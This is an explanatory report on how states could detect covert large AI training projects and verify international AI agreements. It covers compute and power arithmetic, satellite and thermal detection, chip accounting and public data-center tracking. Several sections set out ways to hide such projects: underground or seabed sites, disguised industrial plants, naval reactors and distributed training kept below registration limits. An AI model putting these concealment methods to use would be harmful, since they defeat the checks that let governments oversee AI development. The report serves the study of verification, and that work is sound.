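# Detecting Large AI Projects: Intelligence Capabilities and the Verification of International AI Agreements

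## What there is to detect and who would be looking

Detecting a large AI project means finding out, from outside a country, that its government or one of its companies is building or running artificial intelligence on a scale that matters to other states. The most capable AI models depend on enormous quantities of specialized hardware, which takes up space, draws electricity and has to be made or bought. Intelligence services can look for signs of each. Some governments want to detect these projects because they fear that a rival will build a powerful system in secret. Others would like to limit AI by treaty, which would achieve little if a party could break the treaty unnoticed. A covert AI project is a large AI effort that a state hides from other states, whether or not a treaty forbids it.

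Intelligence agencies disclose almost nothing about what they could find, so most of the public evidence is indirect. It comes from engineering estimates, commercial satellite images, court cases about smuggled chips, and the history of earlier secret programs.

### What a large AI project consists of

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words of text. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write software for a day.

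Compute is the computing power that either job takes. Engineers count it in chips or in single arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. As a rule of thumb, an ordinary language model takes about two operations per parameter for each word-fragment it processes in inference, and about six in training. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion word-fragments thus takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵. Training compute has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board. At that pace, the record at the end of 2026 would be about thirty times the record in mid-2024.

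An AI chip is a processor built for this work. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 as the usual standard. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that practical rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 H100s about a month, or 2,500 about four months. The number of chips at a site therefore limits what its owner can train in a given time, but an observer cannot tell from that number what the owner did train.

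The chips have to be housed in a data center with a large power supply, cooling equipment, and very fast network links so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. (The next section calculates the power, heat and space involved.) A frontier project also needs billions of dollars and engineers with rare experience. A state could try to reduce what is visible by using distributed training, which means training one model on chips spread over many sites instead of in one large cluster.

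The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can get around controls on hardware by renting data center capacity in other jurisdictions. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that rent to Chinese customers, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A search for Chinese or American AI projects that covers only the country's own territory could therefore miss a good deal.

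Training and inference can look much the same from outside. Both use the same chips in the same kind of building, with the same substations and cooling equipment, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. The differences are mostly internal. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange updates, so traffic between them is heavy and their power draw can rise and fall together. Inference consists of many smaller jobs that follow user demand. Someone metering the power line might be able to tell them apart, unless the operator smoothed the load or mixed the two kinds of work.

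Newer training methods make training even harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process favors whatever worked. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. Inference can also threaten rivals, because a state that already has a strong model, or has stolen one, could run many thousands of copies on research or hacking without a large training run.

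### What an agreement could limit

Governments could in principle regulate what a model is able to do, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers, who have full access to their models, have difficulty verifying many of their properties. Most proposals therefore focus on compute, which the board describes as detectable and countable. Its production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

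A cap on training runs might forbid any run above a set number of operations, or any large run without a license. A violation could take place inside a declared site, meaning a data center that its government has reported under the agreement. The owner could say the chips are serving customers while they train a model at three times the limit, with no change to the building. An evader might also stop a run just below the limit, save the parameters, and resume under another name. To check such a rule, inspectors would have to know what the chips did, and Wasil and colleagues think this would probably require chips that keep activity logs.

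Violations of limits on data centers are easier to detect because data centers are physical objects, often very large ones. An agreement could restrict their size, number or location, and a violation would be an undeclared site or a declared one with more capacity than its government reported. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data center: build it underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment is expected.

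Governments could also limit chips, by capping how many a country makes or owns or by keeping a register of where each one is. A violation would then involve chips that left a factory and never arrived at a known site, or chips from an undeclared factory. Chip accounting, which compares the number of chips made with the number located, gives an upper bound on how many could be hidden. It works best while a few companies make nearly all the chips. A country with its own chip industry can supply a secret site from domestic production, and one with a large stock of older chips can use those.

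Restrictions on research would be the hardest to police. If an agreement banned work on methods that reduce the computation needed for training, a violation might involve only a few dozen people at desks with a modest number of chips. Satellites would not detect that, so the evidence would have to come from insiders or intercepted messages. Yet leaving research unrestricted would weaken the other limits over time, because each improvement in method lets a smaller and less visible stock of chips do what once took a large one. A cap on the number of operations used in training would have to fall from time to time to keep the same effect.

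Agreements can also include rules on how AI is used, for instance in weapons, but few militaries would let a rival examine the software in their drones. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

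### Verification and the agencies that would do it

Harack and colleagues define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. Wasil and colleagues add that warning should be reliable, meaning that a violation would very probably come to light, and early, meaning that this would happen before the violator had gained a meaningful advantage. Whether a warning is early enough depends on the detection lag and the breakout time. The detection lag is the time between the start of a covert project and its discovery by another state. The breakout time is how long the project needs, from its start, to gain an advantage that others cannot undo. A detection lag of one year is tolerable if breakout takes three years, but not if it takes six months.

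A state can check on another with permission, through inspectors or devices on the chips, or without it. Arms control treaties call the second approach national technical means, which in that context chiefly refers to satellites and signals interception. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to cover remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. This broader usage is common in writing on AI, but it can mislead, because customs records and whistleblowers differ greatly from a satellite that the other side has agreed not to obstruct.

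Intelligence services classify their work by type of source. Imagery intelligence uses pictures from satellites and aircraft, including infrared and radar images, and is well suited to finding construction sites, cooling equipment and power lines. Signals intelligence intercepts communications and other electronic emissions, and in practice overlaps with hacking into computer networks. Human intelligence comes from recruited agents, defectors and other insiders. Open-source intelligence draws on anything that can be lawfully obtained, such as building permits, procurement notices, job advertisements, company accounts and research papers.

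| Source | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagery | National Reconnaissance Office (builds and runs the satellites); National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (analyzes the pictures) | Aerospace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) |
| Signals and hacking | National Security Agency | PLA Cyberspace Force; Ministry of State Security |
| Human sources | Central Intelligence Agency; Defense Intelligence Agency for military matters | Ministry of State Security; Intelligence Bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department |
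| Open sources | The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and most other agencies | Ministry of State Security and PLA research institutes |

The Chinese column is less certain than the American one because the PLA reorganized its space and cyber forces in 2024, and outsiders know less about how the new bodies divide the work. American companies announce many of their data centers, seek local permits and brief investors, so Chinese analysts can learn a great deal from public sources. American analysts have less public material about China. Both countries also have counterintelligence services, chiefly the FBI and the Ministry of State Security, which would presumably give a covert project their full attention.

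No single kind of source is likely to settle a case. A satellite may find a large building with unusual cooling, but analysts need an intercept or an insider to establish who is using it and for what. In other cases, a source reports a secret program and analysts then have to find the place.

Much of the public debate conflates two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a state could pursue a large AI project without other states noticing in time. Those other states have no cooperation from the state they are watching and no rule to appeal to, but noticing the project may be enough, because a government that learns of a rival's project can speed up its own or try to obstruct it. The second is whether states could check an agreement well enough to rely on it. An agreement can help them, since it may provide declarations to compare with imagery and perhaps a right to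 inspect. But they also need more evidence, because knowing that a data center exists does not show that a training run inside it broke a limit, and a government that makes an accusation must convince its allies, usually without exposing its sources. Suspicion of a project that does not exist could also wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits the size or number of projects to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, ten companies and six countries, not including the United States or China, had signed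 the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

Those two countries now have a channel of their own. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state agency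 Xinhua, says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that another round will take place in November. The White House account matches this, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) observed that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

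That was still unclear two months later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the summit, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the November talks had not yet taken place, and it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

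Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on one substantive point, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Because the pledge covers military use, it is close to the kind of rule that Harack and colleagues expect states to have most trouble verifying. By these accounts, the September and November announcements don't require either country to declare a data center or account for its chips.

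Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks may have some value for detection even without a treaty. The former American officials in Chow's article argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities in AI, and Chinese officials can presumably learn about American AI in the same way.

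## Calculations of the power, heat and space a large AI project needs

An analyst can estimate most of the outward signs of a large AI project with simple arithmetic. Manufacturers publish how much electricity their chips draw, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that has to be removed from the building. From these figures, the analyst can also estimate how big a site a given training run would need. Identifying that site among its neighbors is harder, because many ordinary industrial sites also use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

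### From chips to megawatts

The power a cluster needs is the number of chips multiplied by the draw of each one, including its share of the servers, network switches and cooling. An H100 alone draws about 700 watts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 megawatts (MW) for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the surrounding equipment nearly doubles the load. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 MW for the same cluster, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip. These differences are small compared with the other uncertainties below.

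At the practical rate of 40 percent of an H100's peak, 100 days of work on this cluster comes to

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about nine times the compute Meta used in 2024 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The same calculation in reverse gives the hardware needed for a smaller run, such as one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers. One H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing that run in 100 days would take about 2,900 chips. They would draw just under 4 MW, roughly as much as 3,500 American homes.

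The H100 came out in 2022, and many of the clusters running in 2026 use Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, which come in racks of 72 chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the performance of a rack as 1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. A rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, which comes to about 2 kilowatts per chip once cooling and other overheads are included. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need about 200 MW and perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Each chip draws about 50% more power than an H100 and performs more than twice as many operations a second. The run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 1,300 of these chips, or eighteen racks. The racks would fit in a large classroom, but their cooling equipment would need more space.

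| Training run, finished in 100 days | H100s needed | Power | GB200 chips needed | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 130 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |

If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would be roughly the size shown in the bottom row, and later runs would soon exceed it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, projected that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, which would require more than 2,000 MW even at the GB200's efficiency.

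Stretching the 10²⁶ run from 100 days to a year cuts its power on GB200s from 26 MW to about 7 MW. The builder has to wait longer, and others have more time to notice the project.

The buildings can be small. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square meters, the floor area of a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. A large AI site is unusual because it uses so much power in such a small space.

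### What each part of the site looks like from outside

Construction is the easiest stage to watch, because an observer can compare images from one month to the next. Builders clear the ground, pour foundations, dig cable trenches and set out rows of cooling units and backup generators. An observer who starts looking after construction ends misses this evidence. A warehouse or factory starts out much the same way, though, and an ordinary data center, one not built for AI, looks the same nearly to the end. Ordinary data centers are also common. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI.

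A site that draws 100 MW also needs a high-voltage line and a substation with several large transformers, as do aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. A smelter that makes 300,000 tons of aluminum a year draws nearly 500 MW around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centers even more closely, since they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each.

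An analyst with a utility's records could look for loads that stay flat day and night, as a data center's tends to, but would have to rule out these other customers. Below about 1 MW, they also include hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores.

How much an AI project's power use stands out also depends on the country's generating capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that 30,000 MW of AI demand would take about half of France's capacity and 90 percent of Britain's. The United States has well over a million megawatts and China about three times as much, so a secret 130 MW site would be too small to notice in either country's national statistics.

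Cooling equipment gives the best clue, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it changes with a project's size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 MW of heat, usually with large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of them beside a supermarket-sized building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and offices. A site with 100 needs only a few outdoor air-conditioning units of the kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

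Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, and that detection gets much harder below that. The figure deserves some caution because it rests on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's program for classifying buildings in satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and an intelligence service has better images and more analysts. But the finding also assumes that nobody was trying to hide the buildings.

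Waste heat shows up in infrared images, whose resolution varies widely. The older Landsat-8 satellite records heat in squares 100 meters across, enough to show a warm industrial district, while the British company SatVu sells images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) presents these images as a way for investors to learn when a data center has started up, since chillers and transformers grow warm under load. SatVu is selling the product it describes, and its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is hard to reconcile with Teague and colleagues' point that cloud often blocks thermal satellites. But a published image, described in the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, supports the main claim by showing individual rooftop chillers and transformers at work.

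The site in the picture is a bitcoin mine. Someone who knew only that its chillers and transformers were warm could easily mistake it for an AI cluster. Steel and cement works also run hot, and DataCentreNews UK lists both among the industries SatVu hopes to monitor next. Infrared images are therefore better at showing whether a known site is running than at showing what it does.

Warming of the wider area around a data center looks like a less useful signal. Fortune (2026) describes a Cambridge-led study of land temperatures around more than 6,000 data centers, which found an average rise of about 2°C between 2004 and 2024, with effects up to 10 kilometers away. Waste heat can hardly explain a rise over that distance. Spread over a circle 10 kilometers in radius, 130 MW comes to 0.4 watts per square meter, while sunlight averages about 200. New roofs and pavement, which logistics parks also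 have, probably account for much of the warming.

A builder who wants to stay out of the utility's records can generate power on site, but generators can also be detected, for example by their heat. In April 2025 an environmental group released thermal images of more than 30 gas turbines running without permits at the Colossus data center in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permits, and later permitted 15. Power stations, refineries and gas pipelines use similar turbines, so it helped that the site's purpose was already publicly known. Floodlight used a drone to film a later group of xAI turbines, but a foreign government could not fly one over a guarded site without entering the country's airspace.

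Each of these signs is ambiguous by itself. Cankaya's *Are you secretly training AI?*, a theoretical project from a 2024 course on AI governance, argues that a builder might mask one of them but would struggle to mask several together. That seems right for an ordinary building on the grid, where an odd cooling plant and an odd power load would be two separate reasons to look closer. The argument is less convincing for a site that a government designs to be secret from the start, because one decision, such as putting everything inside an existing smelter, can disguise the power line, the substation and the heat.

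### Hiding the site and what it costs

Published assessments of physical concealment rely mostly on engineering reasoning, with few tests. Teague and colleagues compare the main options and judge that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest. The drawbacks for the builder are moderate. A government that converts a working plant loses the plant's output, has to install cooling suited to computers, and must trust workers who know the plant has changed.

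Underground sites cost more and take longer to build, although technicians can still reach the machines. Rock does not remove the heat, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s inside a mountain has to release the same 130 MW as one in a field, though its owner can choose where the heat comes out. Vibration sensors might detect fans and compressors underground, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be close by, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

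Putting a large cluster on the seabed would probably hide its heat, but maintaining it there would be a worse problem. Teague and colleagues find that the warmth would probably not be detectable at the surface outside shallow or calm water. Sealed servers can be very reliable. Those in Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran a capsule on the seabed off Orkney for two years, failed at about an eighth of the usual rate. But Natick drew 240 kilowatts, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw more than 600 times as much. Large training runs also need constant attention. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Common faults in the network links require someone to unplug or clean a part. On the seabed, the owner would have to install many spares instead and accept serious delays.

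The builder would also need industries that are easy to watch. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar hull-building skills, and about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that construction and upkeep would be more likely to reveal the project than its operation, and that the idea makes sense only for an owner who values secrecy above cost and speed.

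A large AI project could also get its power from naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100, each with an electrical output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly supply a large training effort on that scale, though not easily. Few countries build such reactors, and those that do want them for ships. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a site running on one would have to shed roughly three times as much heat as the chips alone produce.

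Money may not be the main obstacle for a major government. Time could matter more, since a state that spends three extra years digging may fall behind its rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to keep secret, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also call active concealment under-investigated, so this range is an educated guess. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) seem to share the doubt in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which places satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to verification and relies mainly on chips, monitoring devices and people.

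### Spreading the training over many sites

An owner who can't hide one large site may try to spread the training across several smaller ones. Ordinary training exchanges updates constantly and needs network links far faster than a household connection, but newer methods reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then all the sites average their changes and continue from the result. If they synchronize every 20 steps instead of every step, they send a twentieth as much data, and compression cuts this further. However, the copies diverge between synchronizations, which makes the averaged update less useful, and this effect generally grows with the number of sites.

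In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, in which volunteers contribute hardware. They warn that both could make AI projects harder to detect and shut down. How much harder depends on how much efficiency is lost.

Rahman estimated this for a demanding case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Rahman works, has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman built a simulator of an evader who keeps every site below the registration threshold, connects the sites by ordinary broadband,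 and trains for up to two years. The last column of the table below gives the compute a normal cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

| Training run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
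| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first two rows show that a low limit would be hard to enforce. A site with sixteen H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, as much as twenty homes, and satellites would not find 34 sites of that size. Further down the table, the method becomes very wasteful. From the second row to the last, the hardware cost rises by a factor of more than 120, while useful compute rises by a factor of little more than three, partly because a small site can hold only a small model, which gains less and less from further training.

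Rahman doesn't estimate how many staff would be needed, but hardware failure rates give a rough idea of the workload. Meta had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours when training Llama 3.1. At that rate, the 544 chips in the second row would have a failure every four days, which a handful of technicians could handle. The 75,000 chips in the last row would have about 36 a day, spread over 4,706 addresses, for up to two years. Even if many of these needed only a restart, the owner would have to employ traveling repair staff, and Rahman argues that each additional worker is another person who might reveal the project. In a market economy, at least, a private buyer also can't easily spend billions of dollars on chips without leaving a trail.

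MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, describes "tens of thousands of nodes", each visited by technicians. That is several times the largest number in Rahman's table, and the summary doesn't specify which training run would need that many. It also describes a change to the draft treaty that would make owners register clusters with a lot of memory, as well as those with a lot of computing power. MIRI estimates that this would force an evader to use five times as many sites. The summary concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Rahman's paper is more cautious, rating whistleblower programs as highly effective against private evaders but of low effectiveness against a state.

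All of these numbers involve a good deal of extrapolation. The largest published run that used these methods reached 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the run in the second row. Rahman fitted the main efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the last row assumes thousands. The finding that evaders could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP looks fairly reliable, because they would need few sites to do it. The costs at the top of the range could be much too high or much too low.

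Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, conclude instead that distributed training makes looking for buildings the wrong approach. Their example is a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect it reliably, and would be hard to pick out when the world already had about 500 data centers above 10 MW. A government could easily afford the split even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. They would rather track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, than inspect hundreds of data centers that mostly contain no AI chips and sometimes hold government secrets. They still want states to monitor construction as a second check.

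Their example is probably the better guide to what a state would do without an agreement. The state would not have to register anything, so it would have no reason to accept the inefficiency of 16-chip sites. It would only have to keep each site too small to attract attention, which is much easier than the problem in Rahman's simulator. It would still be hard to get 100,000 chips without anyone noticing that they are missing, which is a matter for chip accounting.

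### How legal limits and better algorithms change the signature

Power and space scale with compute, so the size of the site inspectors have to find depends largely on an agreement's compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that include a strict limit on training runs. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and Scher and colleagues at 10²⁴. Exceeding the highest limit within 100 days on GB200 chips would take at least 260 MW, as much power as a small city uses, while exceeding the lowest would take two racks. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as limits are lowered, well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites.

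As algorithms improve, a project needs less power to reach a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that pace, a project that needs 130 MW today could produce an equally capable model with 10 MW in a little over two years, and sooner if the work chips do per watt also keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year. The pace is disputed. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggests that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model might fall as much as 60-fold in a year, which would cut 130 MW to 10 MW in under eight months. Rahman assumes a gain of only 50 percent a year if a treaty restricts research, in which case the same reduction would take more than six years. An agreement that relied on finding buildings could therefore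 need a better method in anywhere from less than a year to most of a decade.

This affects a state that wants to match a known level of ability more than one that wants to lead. Rivals benefit from the same improvements and can apply them to larger runs, so a state that hopes to overtake them will usually still need a cluster of similar size, with the transformers and cooling towers to support it. It could manage with a much smaller one if it found a better method and kept it secret, which would not be detectable from the building.

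## What outside observers have found by watching real data centers

Several research groups track AI data centers using public records and satellite images that anyone can buy, and their results are a rough public test of the estimates above. Unlike an intelligence service, these groups have no agents or intercepts, so a major government could presumably match everything they have done. But nearly all the sites they have studied belong to owners who were not hiding them, which makes their record weaker evidence about secret projects. They have also been better at finding sites and estimating their size than at learning what the chips inside are doing.

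### How Epoch AI finds a site

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI runs the most detailed free tracker. The tracker launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later it covered 96, still mostly American, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, meaning the power that reaches the computers.

The search for a data center usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases as the main sources of leads. For example, the team read in the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The news report had narrowed their search to a county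 of about 1,900 square kilometers, whereas China is about 5,000 times as large.

The team sometimes finds sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. They distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

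In November 2025 the tracked sites held an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's website, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the share had risen to about 27 percent by July 2026. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put it at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

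The 46 percent figure is not the chance of finding any given site, because the team works mainly on the largest data centers, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and started with the United States. Much of the missing compute is probably in buildings the team hasn't looked for yet, and the threefold rise in a year seems to reflect extra work more than any change in how visible the sites are. However, the team acknowledges that it is missing many data centers below 100 megawatts (MW), the size a careful evader would probably choose.

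### Estimating power and chips

Once the researchers have a location, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment. They fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, so that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit give its approximate capacity. The calculation is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

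where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, the team counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building lists a water flow that works out to almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI warns that a unit's true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors were smaller where the team had another figure for comparison, with the model's estimates falling between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because the team adjusted the model using the same reference figures. Their further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent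 of the time.

The larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard data center is a more serious problem for fan counts because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Amazon presumably chose the design for ordinary commercial reasons, but a state that wanted to hide a data center could copy it. The team expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, though such a state could space them out.

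Permits help catch these mistakes. American data centers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the power of each and a site plan. For the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, the team has six separate sources on power, whose figures range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. For a secret site, observers would perhaps have only the pictures.

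Estimating compute from power requires another assumption, about which chips the data center contains. Sometimes the owner has announced them. Otherwise, the team infers the type from estimates of which chips each company bought at the time.

### Two sites compared with their owners' claims

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows two sites in more detail. One is a 100 MW data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, UAE. Khazna announced the project on October 15, 2024, and said it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before, with a resolution of only ten meters, shows the outline of the plot and disturbed earth inside it, so the claim was accurate.

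Khazna's later claims were less reliable. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows parts of the building still without foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation's analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. The company had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for finishing an initial phase.

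Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a government with a secret project would understate it or stay silent. Comparing dated claims with dated pictures would also reveal an understatement, so it is a promising way to check declared sites under an agreement. It is less useful for discovering undeclared ones. The archive has an image of the Ajman plot from May 2024, five months before the announcement, which shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units next to a housing development. An analyst who saw it then would have had little reason to think of AI.

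The other site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where images showed three substations. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image that gave capacities of 8 MW for one substation and 150 MW for another. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so an analyst could guess that it would supply a similar amount, and the utility later confirmed this. Epoch's estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. An observer who relied only on the cooling equipment would therefore have known the site's general scale but not whether it complied with a limit of, say, 250 MW.

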